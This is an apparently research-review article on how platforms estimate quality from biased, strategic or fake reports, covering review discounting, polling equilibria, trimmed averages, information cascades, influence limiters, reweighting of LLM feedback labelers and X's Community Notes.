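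The platform has to keep its commitment to a weight of 0.59. Once users have written their reports for that weight, the best weight for reading them is 0.74, which would reduce the loss to 0.258. But if users expect the platform to make that change, they exaggerate more and the benefit disappears. A platform that keeps re-estimating the weight from new data would start at 1 if it expected honesty, drop to 0.50 when it saw how users responded, rise to 0.80 when they exaggerated less, and settle at 0.68 after further corrections. Each step improves its use of the latest data, but the final loss is higher than it would be under the commitment.

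Competition makes such a commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a bank that deliberately underuses credit data, which would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. A single bank has little effect on how borrowers behave, so its estimates get worse and it gains almost nothing from changes in their behavior. Their advice is better suited to a platform large enough for its rule to change what users do, and they mention Amazon's use of reviews.

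They also point out that sellers who pay for fake reviews may be more likely to cut corners on quality. Motives and quality are then negatively correlated, which makes exaggeration more harmful because it raises the reports of poor items most. If the correlation is −0.5 and the other constants stay at 1, the loss is 0.529 without commitment and 0.430 with it. Commitment therefore reduces the loss by about 0.10, more than three times as much as when motives and quality are uncorrelated.

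All these results use a linear rule, in which each extra unit in a report raises the estimate by the same amount. A linear rule is optimal when experience and motives have a joint normal distribution or another elliptical distribution. When some users are honest and the others all share the same motive, a platform could do better by treating extreme reports differently from ordinary ones. In slides on the paper (2020), Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules typically do better, but that linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to.

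The advice to reduce the weight also depends on what the platform wants to know. Frankel and Kartik show that it reverses if the platform cares enough about gaming ability itself, and that it could reverse if the effort people put into raising their scores is valuable. *Stakes and Signals* (2024) compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either for school accountability, with little at stake for them, or for admission to top universities. Raising the stakes widened the gap between rich and poor students, as one would expect if richer students prepared more, but it also made scores better at predicting how students did at university. Preparing for an exam may reveal something useful about a student, while buying praise for a hotel is less likely to reveal anything good about the hotel.

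Frankel and Kartik suggest that a platform with several kinds of data reduce the weight most on whatever is easiest to manipulate. A hotel site, for example, could rely less on anonymous ratings and more on repeat bookings, which cost more to fake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) developed a method that accounts for how hard each behavior is to manipulate when estimating decision rules. The rules are designed to remain stable even when people know exactly how they work.

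### When distorted ratings help other users

Users sometimes distort their ratings to help other people's work reach a wider audience. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some campaigns ask users to engage with posts or books that the platform is thought to be suppressing. The paper gives conditions under which such a campaign helps some users and leaves nobody worse off.

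Their platform recommends one item to each user. It can't learn every user's taste for every item, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings and uses them to fill in the rest. Suppose a book site has 400 mainstream users, 100 for each of four popular books, and four users who all like the same niche book. Each user rates their favourite 5 and everything else 0. In this simple case, the strength of each book's pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the sum of the book's squared ratings, which is 50 for each popular book and 10 for the niche one. If the site ignores patterns weaker than 20, it never learns what the niche readers like and recommends them a popular book they don't want.

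Now suppose 25 fans of each popular book rate the niche book 4, although they have no interest in it. The weakest pattern in the ratings then has a strength of about 32, so the site keeps every pattern and recommends the niche book to the four people who like it. No one else's recommendation changes. The 100 users who distorted their ratings still get their own favourites because they rated those 5.

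Several assumptions produce this result:

- Mainstream and niche users have separate tastes, and the platform learns too little to serve the niche users when everyone is honest. They receive items worth nothing to them, so a campaign can't make their recommendations worse. An appendix extends the results to groups whose tastes overlap.
- The false rating is lower than every mainstream user's rating of their favourite item. If the 100 helpers had rated the niche book 6, the site would have recommended it to them too.
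- The campaign is large enough, and its false ratings high enough, for the platform to notice the new pattern, but the helpers still look different from niche readers.
- Each user gets a personal recommendation. On a hotel site that shows everyone the same rating, a false 4 would mislead every traveller who relied on it.
- Users' welfare depends only on what the platform recommends to them. The time the helpers spend on books they don't like counts for nothing, whereas in the exaggeration model each user bears the cost of distortion.

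Mainstream users gain nothing themselves by joining, so they will join only if they care at least a little about niche readers. Fedorova and colleagues show that the campaign also benefits a platform that wants accurate recommendations or more engagement. The gain in engagement follows directly from measuring it as the sum of all ratings, which false high ratings increase.

They also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, where the assumptions don't hold exactly. They trained a recommender based on a language model on readers' real histories, then on versions in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books had added niche books and authors to their shelves. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for the niche readers it was meant to help and barely changed overall accuracy.

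## Do more reports repair the damage?

A popular hotel gets thousands of reviews, and averaging that many removes most of the random error. Whether averaging also removes the effect of biased reporters depends on what the platform knows about them and on whether users write different reviews when there are more reviewers.

### When the platform knows the shares

Suppose quality is a matter of degree. Let v be the fraction of honest users who are satisfied with an item, and suppose they write independently. As in the one-report formulas, a share u of reporters always write "high" and a share d always write "low". The expected fraction of positive reports is

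f = u + (1 − u − d)v,

so a platform that knows both shares can recover v:

v = (f − u) / (1 − u − d).

If 20% of reviewers praise every hotel and 68% of a hotel's reviews are positive, the site should conclude that (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80, or 60%, of the honest reviewers were satisfied.

With n reports, the observed fraction has a standard error of √[f(1 − f)/n]. Dividing by 1 − u − d to estimate v multiplies this error by 1/(1 − u − d). If half of the reporters are biased, the error doubles, and the platform needs roughly four times as many reports to bring it back down. The next table gives the number of reports needed for a 95% margin of error of three percentage points when v is 0.6 and half of the biased reporters push each way.

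| Share of biased reporters | Reports needed | Reports needed if the platform could delete the biased ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 10% | 1,270 | 1,140 |
| 20% | 1,620 | 1,280 |
| 50% | 4,230 | 2,050 |
| 90% | 106,700 | 10,200 |

When half of the reports are worthless, a platform that could identify them would need only twice as many reports. The rest of the increase comes from not knowing which half to delete. The direction of bias also matters a little. If the biased half all wrote "high", 80% of reports would be positive. A fraction that close to 1 varies less between samples, so about 2,730 reports would be enough. In every row, the error still falls towards zero as reports accumulate.

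### When the platform knows only a limit on the share

If the platform doesn't know u and d, some error remains however many reports arrive. Suppose 68% of a very large number of reviews are positive, and the platform knows only that at most 20% of reviewers are biased. Then v is (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.60 if 20% are biased and all push up, and 0.68/0.80 = 0.85 if they all push down. Every value in between is also possible, and the platform can't tell from the count of positive reviews which is correct.

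The next table adds ordinary sampling error to this range, by allowing a 95% margin around the observed 68%.

| Reports | Lowest plausible v | Highest plausible v |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Going from 100 reports to 10,000 removes most of the uncertainty that more data can remove. After that, a tighter upper bound on the share of biased reviewers would help the site far more than additional reports. If the site could show that at most 5% of reviewers were biased, the range would shrink to between 0.66 and 0.72.

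Charles Manski and Joel Horowitz worked out ranges of this kind in 1995 for survey data that contain an unknown share of bad answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 survey of the field, says they distinguished "contaminated" data, where errors are independent of the answers the researcher wants, from "corrupted" data, where they may not be. The range above is for contaminated data, since it treats the honest guests as representative. To estimate how many of all its reviewers were really satisfied, the site must also count the biased ones, whose experiences may have differed from everyone else's. The range then widens to between 0.48 and 0.88, because as many as 20 of every 100 reviews could be false in either direction.

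Horowitz and Manski also defined a breakdown point, which *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) describes as the largest share of bad data at which the bounds still rule anything out. In the hotel example it is 68%. If more than 68% of reviewers might be biased, all the positive reviews could be automatic and v could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds therefore require a limit on the biased share. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026), which restates the 1995 bounds, assumes that this limit is known or that the data determine it.

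A site with many hotels can get some of this information from the reviews themselves. No hotel can have a smaller fraction of positive reviews than u, because the automatic praise is always there. If only 8% of one hotel's thousands of reviews are positive, u is at most about 0.08, and the lower end of the range for the hotel with 68% positive reviews rises from 0.60 to 0.65. This works only if every hotel attracts the same share of automatic praise, but the evidence on purchased reviews suggests that weak products attract more.

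If quality has only two levels, a limit on the share of biased reviewers can be enough to tell good hotels from poor ones. Suppose honest guests independently judge both kinds correctly 80% of the time. If at most 20% of reviewers are biased, a good hotel gets at least 64% "high" reports in the long run and a poor one at most 36%, so a large sample separates them even if the site never learns u or d. The two ranges meet when the limit reaches 37.5%. Above that, a hotel with half its reports "high" could be of either kind.

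### When the platform guesses wrong

A platform that guesses a single value for the share instead of using a range can become confident in a wrong answer. Suppose that u is 0.2 and d is 0, and that 60% of honest guests are satisfied, so 68% of reviews are positive. If the platform assumes that u is 0.1, it calculates (0.68 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.64. With 100 reviews, its 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.75, which includes the true value of 0.60. Beyond about 520 reviews, the interval excludes 0.60, and more reviews only narrow it around 0.64.

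If u′ is the assumed share, the permanent error is

(u − u′)(1 − v) / (1 − u′).

The error is largest for the worst hotels. With the same wrong guess, a hotel that satisfies 20% of its honest guests gets an estimate of 29%, while one that satisfies all its honest guests gets the correct estimate of 100%. Underestimating automatic praise therefore makes hotels look more alike than they are.

People seem to have trouble choosing the right correction. In *Inference from Biased Polls*, participants predicted how others had behaved in eight situations, sometimes using poll answers in which respondents had overstated their virtue. Participants were reasonably sceptical of these answers but did not adjust their scepticism to the direction of the exaggeration, even though that direction was predictable.

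### Why honesty can fail in a large poll

The calculations so far hold the shares fixed while the number of reports grows, but a user who would be honest in a small group may not be in a large one. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, studied a policymaker who polls constituents before choosing a policy. They found that an equilibrium in which everyone answers honestly exists if the poll is small, but not if it is large. Their respondents are less extreme than reporters who always want a higher estimate. Each wants the policy to follow the truth, but shifted in one direction, like the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model.

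*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) gives an explicit condition for honesty in a model of this kind. Applied to the hotel site, the model assumes that the true fraction of good stays is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each guest's stay is good with that probability. If n guests report honestly and l of the reports are positive, the site's best estimate of the fraction is (l + 1)/(n + 2), so changing one report moves the estimate by 1/(n + 2).

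Suppose a guest had a bad stay and wants the estimate to be b above the truth. An honest report leaves it b below what she wants. A false "high" raises it by 1/(n + 2), which may take it too far. She prefers honesty if

b ≤ 1 / [2(n + 2)].

Galeotti and colleagues have k + 3 instead of n + 2, where k is the number of honest messages, because the reader in their model also has their own observation.

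A guest with b = 0.05 would be honest if the site had three reports, because lying would move the estimate by 0.20 and leave it 0.15 higher than she wants, while honesty leaves it only 0.05 too low. With 98 reports, she would lie, because lying moves the estimate by only 0.01, bringing it closer to what she wants. The site can get at most eight honest reports from guests like her. With n = 8 honest reports, its loss is 1/[6(n + 2)], or 0.017, compared with 0.083 without any reports. If 100 guests all had this bias and nine reported honestly, all nine would be tempted to lie. So in any equilibrium where each guest is either honest or uninformative, at least 92 of the 100 reports add nothing.

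Large polls do better when respondents want to move policy in different directions. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) describes Morgan and Stocken's model, in which centrists, whose aims are close to the policymaker's, answer honestly, while extremists give the answer that suits their side, whatever they have observed. As the poll grows, only respondents closer to the policymaker's position remain honest, so the share of centrists shrinks towards zero. Their number still grows without limit, and the policymaker eventually learns the truth. This requires enough people on both sides. A policymaker whose views are isolated never learns everything, however large the poll.

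The estimator at the start of this section applies here, with upward extremists as u and downward extremists as d, except that both shares now depend on n. Suppose biases are spread evenly from −B to B. In the hotel version of the model, the cutoff in a large poll is about twice the variance of the site's estimate. If s is the share of centrists, that variance is about 1/(4ns²). The cutoff also equals sB, which gives

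s ≈ 1 / (2Bn)^(1/3).

The following approximate figures use B = 0.05, so that nobody wants the estimate to be more than 0.05 from the truth.

| Reports | Share of centrists | Number of centrists | Standard error | Standard error if all were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |

Collecting a thousand times as many reports reduces the error by a factor of about three, compared with 32 if reporters were honest.

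Morgan and Stocken found that polling statistics which ignore this behavior give biased estimates and misstate the margin of error. In the first row of the table, 45% of reports are automatic praise and another 45% are automatic criticism, so if 80% of stays are good, only 53% of reports are positive. The usual method would estimate the share of good stays at 53%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. A site that corrected for the automatic reports would get 80%, with a margin of about ten points. Morgan and Stocken constructed estimators that make such a correction, but a site can use them only if it knows how reporters' biases are distributed.

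They also compared polls with referendums, where a vote decides between two policies. Citizens convey some information in a referendum even when they would convey none in a poll. A referendum binds the policymaker to a rule, while a poll lets the policymaker interpret the answers freely.

Other models of polling reach similar conclusions. *What's in a poll?* (Burke and Taylor, 2008) considers respondents who want to influence whether other people vote. Honest answers are an equilibrium if the electorate is small and voting is almost no burden, but not if the electorate is large or voting is burdensome. Bernhardt and colleagues also describe a 2005 model by Adam Meirowitz, in which respondents state their ideal policy and two candidates respond to the results. Honesty is almost never an equilibrium. In some equilibria, every respondent claims to be as extreme as possible, so the answers reveal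 only which side each person is on. Similarly, if a review site received only one-star and five-star ratings, they would show only whether each reviewer's opinion was positive or negative.

### Trimming the extremes

A platform that doesn't know whether its biased reporters report too high or too low could discard the highest and lowest reports and average the rest, as some sports do with judges' scores. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that this is the best rule under certain conditions. They assume the worst case, in which the dishonest reporters know the true quality, see everyone else's reports and can collude.

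In the model, an item is good or poor and each report is "high" or "low". If k of n reporters are adversaries, the rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports and publishes the share of "high" reports among the rest. With ten adversaries and 100 reports, 68 of them "high", it discards ten "high" and ten "low" reports and publishes 58/80, or 0.725. The known-share estimator gives the same answer if 10% of reporters always write "high" and 10% always write "low". If at least 90 of the 100 reports are "high", the rule publishes 1 because it discards every "low" report.

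Guo and Kong judge a rule by its worst-case regret. This is how much larger its expected error is than that of someone who knows which reports are honest and how the honest reporters' mistakes are related, in the situation where that gap is widest. They measure error by the absolute distance from the truth. Let γ be the share of adversaries and e the probability that an honest report is wrong. The regret of the trimmed average is then

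(1 − γ)e / (1 − 2γ).

The number of reporters doesn't appear in this formula, so ten adversaries among 100 reporters do as much damage as 1,000 among 10,000. The next table uses the running example, where 30% of hotels are good and honest guests are right 80% of the time.

| Share of adversaries | Trimmed average | Plain average | Always publishing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
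| 10% | 0.225 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The result has several conditions:

- Every honest reporter has the same accuracy and tells the truth. Guo and Kong do not model their incentives.
- A "high" from one honest reporter makes it more likely than not that the item is good, and a "low" makes it more likely than not that the item is poor.
- The platform knows the number of adversaries, or at least has a good estimate.
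- The share of adversaries is small enough. If an honest reporter writes "high" about a good item with probability a and about a poor one with probability b, γ can't exceed a/(1 + a), (1 − b)/(2 − b), x/(p + x) or y/(1 − p + y), where x = pa − (1 − p)b and y = (1 − p)(1 − b) − p(1 − a).

The strictest of these limits for the hotel site is 25%. At that point in the table, trimming becomes no better than publishing 0 for every hotel, and above it the best rule ignores the reports.

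Guo and Kong say that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the platform's guess at the number of adversaries. The formula in their Lemma 4.3 has a sign reversed, since as written it would make a plain average better than the rule they prove to be optimal. With the sign corrected and ten adversaries among 100 reporters, regret is 0.28 if the platform trims nothing, 0.225 if it trims ten reports from each end, and about 0.26 if it trims 20 from each end.

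The regret stays at 0.20 even without adversaries because Guo and Kong allow honest reporters to make the same mistakes together. In one of their examples, five honest reporters produce either one or five "highs" about a good item, and either none or four about a poor one. Someone who knew this pattern could always tell from the count whether the item was good. But adding one adversary who writes "low" about good items and "high" about poor ones makes the total either one or five in both cases, so the count no longer distinguishes them.

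If honest guests made their mistakes independently, the site could do much better. With ten adversaries and 90 honest guests, a good hotel would get about 72 "high" reports or more and a poor one about 28 or fewer, so the site could call a hotel good when more than half its reports were "high" and almost never be wrong. Trimming therefore best suits a platform that suspects that its honest users make the same mistakes, for instance because they all stayed during the same noisy week.

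Trimming can also make an estimate worse if the bias runs in one direction and quality is a matter of degree. In the earlier example, 60% of honest guests were satisfied, 20% of reviewers praised everything and 68% of reviews were positive. Trimming 20% of reviews from each end raises the estimate from 68% to 80%, further from the true 60%.

Under squared error, the platform also needs to know the prior and the accuracy of honest reporters. Guo and Kong prove that if it knows only the prior, it can do no better than publish that prior, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.21 in the example. If it knows both and 10% of reporters are adversaries, its best rule keeps every estimate between 0.11 and 0.60 and lowers the regret to 0.154. One report from a guest known to be honest would give a loss of 0.143, so in the worst case any number of reports from this crowd is slightly less useful than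 that single report.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures, with adversaries who always contradicted the majority. Their rule for squared error did better than a plain average or a majority vote, though the majority vote came close because most of the classifiers were right. When there were few adversaries and they answered at random, the plain average did best.

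### When users see earlier reports

On most sites, people read earlier reviews before they buy, and what they buy influences the next person. As a result, a long record can contain very little information. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people ignore what they have learned themselves and copy those before them.

*Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (Poojary and Berry, 2025) calculates how fake buyers affect this process. An item is equally likely to be good or bad. Users arrive one at a time, each with a private impression that is right with probability p, and each sees whether each earlier user bought the item. Buying brings a payoff of 1/2 if the item is good and −1/2 if it is bad. A known share of users are fakes who always appear to buy.

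With p = 0.7 and no fakes, a third user with a bad impression should still buy if the first two bought, since two good impressions outweigh one bad one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their purchases reveal nothing, even if there are thousands of them. A cascade starts after 3.4 users on average. If the item is bad, there is a 15.5% chance that everyone ends up buying it.

Users who know about the fakes give a purchase less weight than a refusal, because only genuine users refuse. When fakes make up 31% of users, a purchase counts half as much as a refusal, and it takes three purchases in a row to start a buying cascade instead of two. A slight increase in the share of fakes can therefore make a buying cascade less likely.

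| Share of fakes | Bad items that end in a buying cascade | Good items that end in a buying cascade | Long-run payoff per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 84.5% | 0.172 |
| Just under 31% | 36.5% | 85.2% | 0.122 |
| Just over 31% | 21.5% | 76.5% | 0.138 |

Further drops occur at about 48% and 58%. Even a tiny share of fakes reduces the chance of a wrong buying cascade from 15.5% to 13.8%, because a purchase and a refusal no longer cancel exactly. Genuine users are still worse off than they would be without fakes, since they also reject more good items. The sharp jumps depend on everyone having equally reliable impressions and knowing the exact share of fakes, so they are unlikely to appear in this form on a real site.

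*Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) adds fake users who always refuse to buy. Using simulations and approximations with p = 0.7, Han finds that more of these users generally make a wrong buying cascade less likely and smooth out the sudden drops. If they make up 10% of users, the drop at 31% moves to 28%. But Han reports results only for bad items, where constant refusals push other users towards the truth.

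Poojary and Berry compare three ways a platform can alter the record users see: adding fake purchases, removing purchases that may be fake, and changing those purchases into refusals. For a wide range of values of p, changing them works best when fakes are rare, and removing them works best when fakes are common. Adding more fakes is best in some intervals in between. Glazer and colleagues find that editing never helps. The results differ because honest reviewers in Glazer and colleagues' model report what they experienced, whatever others have written.

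Poojary and Berry also mention earlier work in which the first users see only their own impressions, which helps later users. This restores the conditions that the estimator at the start of the section needs. If the site hid the record from the first 100 users and 31% of them were fakes, about 52 would buy the item if it were bad and about 79 if it were good. A site that called an item good after 67 or more purchases would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

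### Two false ratings

Earlier reviews also influence which items people try. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated a site with 50 items where one malicious reviewer posts only two ratings, the highest possible for the worst item and the lowest possible for the best. Each item starts with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. Simulated users then arrive one at a time, tend to choose items with high average ratings, and review them honestly but with some random error.

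The two false ratings increased the site's overall error most when items had no earlier reviews. With two honest reviews per item the increase was much smaller, and with five or ten it was close to negligible. Part of this is arithmetic, since a false five-star rating raises the average of an item with two honest two-star reviews to 3.0, but that of an item with ten such reviews only to 2.3. The rest came from the ranking, which drew more attention to falsely praised items and less to falsely criticized ones.

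Fujisaki and Yang also varied the share of contrarian users, who prefer items with low averages, from 0% to 50%. Most of the benefit came from the increase to 10%. Contrarians did more to stop the worst item from rising than to help the best one recover. In preliminary comparisons, a reviewer who falsely rated many items did less harm than one who falsely rated only two, because the many false ratings partly evened out the rating differences that direct users' attention.

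Fujisaki and Yang got these results from a simulated site with a single attacker who acts early, and did not test them on real reviews. They suggest that platforms delay or reduce the influence of popularity until each item has a minimum number of honest reviews, and show users a wider variety of items in the meantime.

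## Can a platform learn which reporters to trust?

Trimming the highest and lowest reports ignores what each person has reported before. If people keep the same account, a platform can compare their past reports with what it later learned about the items and give more weight to those who were right. This is easiest when the platform soon learns the truth, as when other drivers reach the place where someone reported a wreck. If it never learns the truth, it can only compare reporters with one another.

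### Influence that reporters have to earn

In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a rule for recommender systems that gives new raters almost no influence. The system processes ratings in the order they arrive, and each one changes its prediction of how much a particular user will like an item. When that user later rates the item, the system raises or lowers each earlier rater's credit according to how much their rating reduced or increased the prediction's error. On the next item, the harm a rater can do is limited to their credit so far plus a small starting allowance.

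Suppose the hotel site measures its error as squared error and gives each new account an allowance of 0.01, the most that account can add to the error. Its estimate for a hotel is 0.3 when a new reviewer writes "high". If the site fully trusted the reviewer to be right 80% of the time, it would raise the estimate to 0.63. But if the hotel were poor, that would add 0.31 to the squared error, which exceeds the allowance, so the site raises the estimate only to 0.32. The next table follows a reviewer who praises five hotels that all turn out to be good.

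| Report | Credit and allowance beforehand | Site's estimate after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Fifth | 0.60 | 0.63 (full influence) |

A reviewer who only repeats what earlier reviews have established barely changes the estimate, so he earns little credit.

A dishonest reviewer can also earn credit, and after four accurate reports he has enough to praise two poor hotels and raise their estimates to 0.63 and 0.62. His accurate reports reduce total squared error by 0.59 and his lies increase it by 0.60, so the net harm is 0.01, which equals his starting allowance.

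In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami show that if each account starts with an allowance of c/n, an attacker with n fake accounts can't do more than c of net damage, however few honest raters there are. In the example, 100 fake accounts could add at most 1 to the site's total squared error. The limit applies to the total, so it doesn't protect the travellers who book the two poor hotels. Resnick and Sami add that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

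The rule also makes the site ignore much of what honest newcomers report. The total information lost from each genuine rater across all items is at most proportional to log(n/c). Resnick and Sami prove that any rule with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case, because an informed newcomer at first looks like a lucky guesser. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the hotel site would have to require seven correct reports instead of four before the reviewer in the table reached full influence. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone.

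The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might also post a rating because of how the system will combine it with later ones, and Resnick and Sami left that problem to future work. The rule also needs a trustworthy final rating for each item, which a site that publishes one rating for everybody would have to get from guests it could trust.

### Reweighting the people who train language models

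Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar idea to language models. Developers show people, called labelers, two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. In Hao and Duan's model, each labeler reports a probability that the first response is better. The system trains on a weighted average of these reports, and customers' experience later reveals which response really was better. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the system multiplies it by

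1 − α × (the labeler's average squared error in that round),

where α sets the size of the penalty.

Labelers who want as much weight as possible should then report what they believe, for the same reason that expected quality was the platform's best estimate under squared error. If a labeler thinks the first response has a 0.7 chance of being better, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30. With five labelers and 100 rounds, α is about 0.12 under Hao and Duan's formula, and a labeler who exaggerated like this in every round would finish with about a third of an honest labeler's expected weight.

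Hao and Duan measure the system by its regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the most accurate labeler in hindsight. They prove that regret under their reweighting rule grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls towards zero. This doesn't happen if the system simply averages the reports. For example, if one of five labelers is always right and the other four always report 0.5, the simple average has a squared error of 0.16 in every round, whereas reweighting brings the error below 0.01 after 100 rounds. But low regret means only that the system does about as well as its best labeler, who may not be very accurate.

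The median also fails in their model. They assume that each labeler wants the system to select their own report. Labelers therefore try to guess the middle report, and may all settle on a number that none of them believes. The median can encourage honesty if people instead want the result to be close to their own view, a case the next section covers.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. First, labelers want only future weight. A labeler who wanted the model to give longer answers would value weight as a way to get them, and would eventually use it for that. Second, Hao and Duan assume that labelers care about the size of their own weight, although influence depends on how it compares with other people's. If the only other labeler had equal weight and reported 1, a labeler who believed 0.7 and wanted the largest expected share of the weight in the next round would report about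 0.69, a small distortion.

The second assumption is that the system later observes the true preference. Customers may disagree about which response was better, and some may have their own reasons to misreport. Hao and Duan's simulations don't test either assumption. They used real Reddit posts as prompts but generated both the labelers' preferences and the true preferences at random.

### Telling the truth now to be believed later

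When a platform keeps records on its reporters, a biased reporter has a reason to be accurate for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes how a person with uncertain motives can become credible by consistently giving accurate information, and when that person benefits from using the reputation to mislead.

For example, suppose a reporter who sees quality perfectly reviews two hotels, and the site learns the truth about the first before reading the second review. As in the running example, 30% of hotels are good. The reporter has a 0.3 chance of being upward-biased and a 0.7 chance of being honest. If he is biased, he will write "high" about the second hotel whatever he sees, because he has no later reviews to protect. After reading "high", the site will estimate a 0.59 chance that the hotel is good if it still gives him a 0.3 chance of being biased, but only a 0.3 chance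 if it caught him lying about the first hotel. Avoiding being caught therefore raises the second estimate by 0.29.

Suppose the first hotel is poor and the site expects everyone to tell the truth about it. A lie would raise the site's estimate of the hotel from 0 to 1. If the second hotel matters four times as much to the reporter, his reputation is worth 4 × 0.29, or about 1.15. That is more than he would gain by lying, so he admits that the first hotel is poor. The site gets an accurate review of the first hotel but an unreliable one of the second, which matters more. It also can't infer anything about his honesty from his clean record, since every reporter would have one.

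If the two hotels matter equally, a biased reporter lies about a poor first hotel roughly 90% of the time. At that rate, admitting that the hotel is poor is such strong evidence of honesty that he is indifferent between admitting it and lying.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that advisers in this research usually build trust early, then exploit it and lose it. The influence limiter still allows this, but it caps the harm at the earlier benefit plus the starting allowance. Hao and Duan's labelers never exploit their weight, because the model gives them no other goal.

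Morris points out that the dishonest advisers in Sobel's model want the opposite of what the decision maker wants. In 1992, Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended the model to advisers who sometimes make honest mistakes. A wrong report no longer proves that the adviser is dishonest, so a biased adviser can lie occasionally and keep some credibility.

### When honest reporters hide good news

Sobel assumed that honest advisers tell the truth, as did Bénabou and Laroque. Morris showed that an honest adviser may lie to avoid looking biased. In his opening example, a social scientist who is not racist advises a policymaker and has concluded that affirmative action is ill-conceived. If she says so, the policymaker may suspect racism and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend the policy, even though she cares only about good decisions.

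In the first of the two periods in Morris's game, advisers still have a reputation to protect. Suppose good and poor items are equally common, an adviser's information is right three times out of four, and half of advisers are honest. Biased advisers always send a favourable message. If honest ones report what they see, the decision maker revises the chance that the adviser is honest as follows:

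| Message | True quality, seen later | Chance that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | Good or poor | 1 |
| Favourable | Good | 0.43 |
| Favourable | Poor | 0.20 |

Even correct praise lowers the adviser's reputation from 0.5 to 0.43, because biased advisers praise every good item, while honest ones praise only the three in four that look good to them.

An honest adviser who has seen favourable evidence must therefore choose between helping with this decision and being believed about the next one. Hiding the evidence adds about 0.22 to the expected squared error now, but it makes her fully credible, which reduces the expected error in the next decision by about 0.019. Hiding it is worthwhile if the next decision is more than about 12 times as important as this one.

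This can make communication break down. If honest advisers often hide good news, an unfavourable message is less informative. Sending a false one then does less harm to the current decision, which gives them even more reason to do it. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the decision maker learns nothing from the first message.

Keeping records can still help, because biased advisers may lie less in the first period and the decision maker learns more about whom to trust in the second. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. With only two possible messages, honest advisers can tell the truth if biased advisers are equally likely to push in either direction. On a finer scale, however, honest advisers' messages would tend to cluster in the middle.

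In Morris's model, the decision maker would generally want to promise advisers a reward for accuracy, but can't. A platform can make that promise by using the influence limiter, which gives a reviewer credit for correct praise even if biased reviewers write most of the praise on the site.

### Judging reporters by agreement

On many questions, the platform never learns the truth, so it may instead reward people whose reports agree with its eventual decision. Community Notes, a program on X (then Twitter), introduced such a rule in September 2022. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after the rule was introduced.

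Contributors to the program write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm explains each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The Community Notes algorithm estimates viewpoint scores from patterns of agreement among raters. The viewpoint term in its model accounts for praise from people who share a note's viewpoint, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other to get a high helpfulness score. X displays notes that score at least 0.4.

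The 2022 rule gave each contributor a Rating Impact score, which rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their five latest notes end up with a "not helpful" status.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared activity before and after October 1, 2022, using public data from June 2022 to May 2023. X doesn't publish the viewpoint scores, so they reconstructed each week's scores by running X's open-source algorithm on all the ratings up to that week.

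| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint alignment and ratings | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The correlation covers 1,202 users active in both periods. It measures how well the match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint predicts the rating. When Alimohammadi and colleagues randomly shuffled the ratings between the two periods, the correlation rarely fell as much as it had in the real data (p = 0.004).

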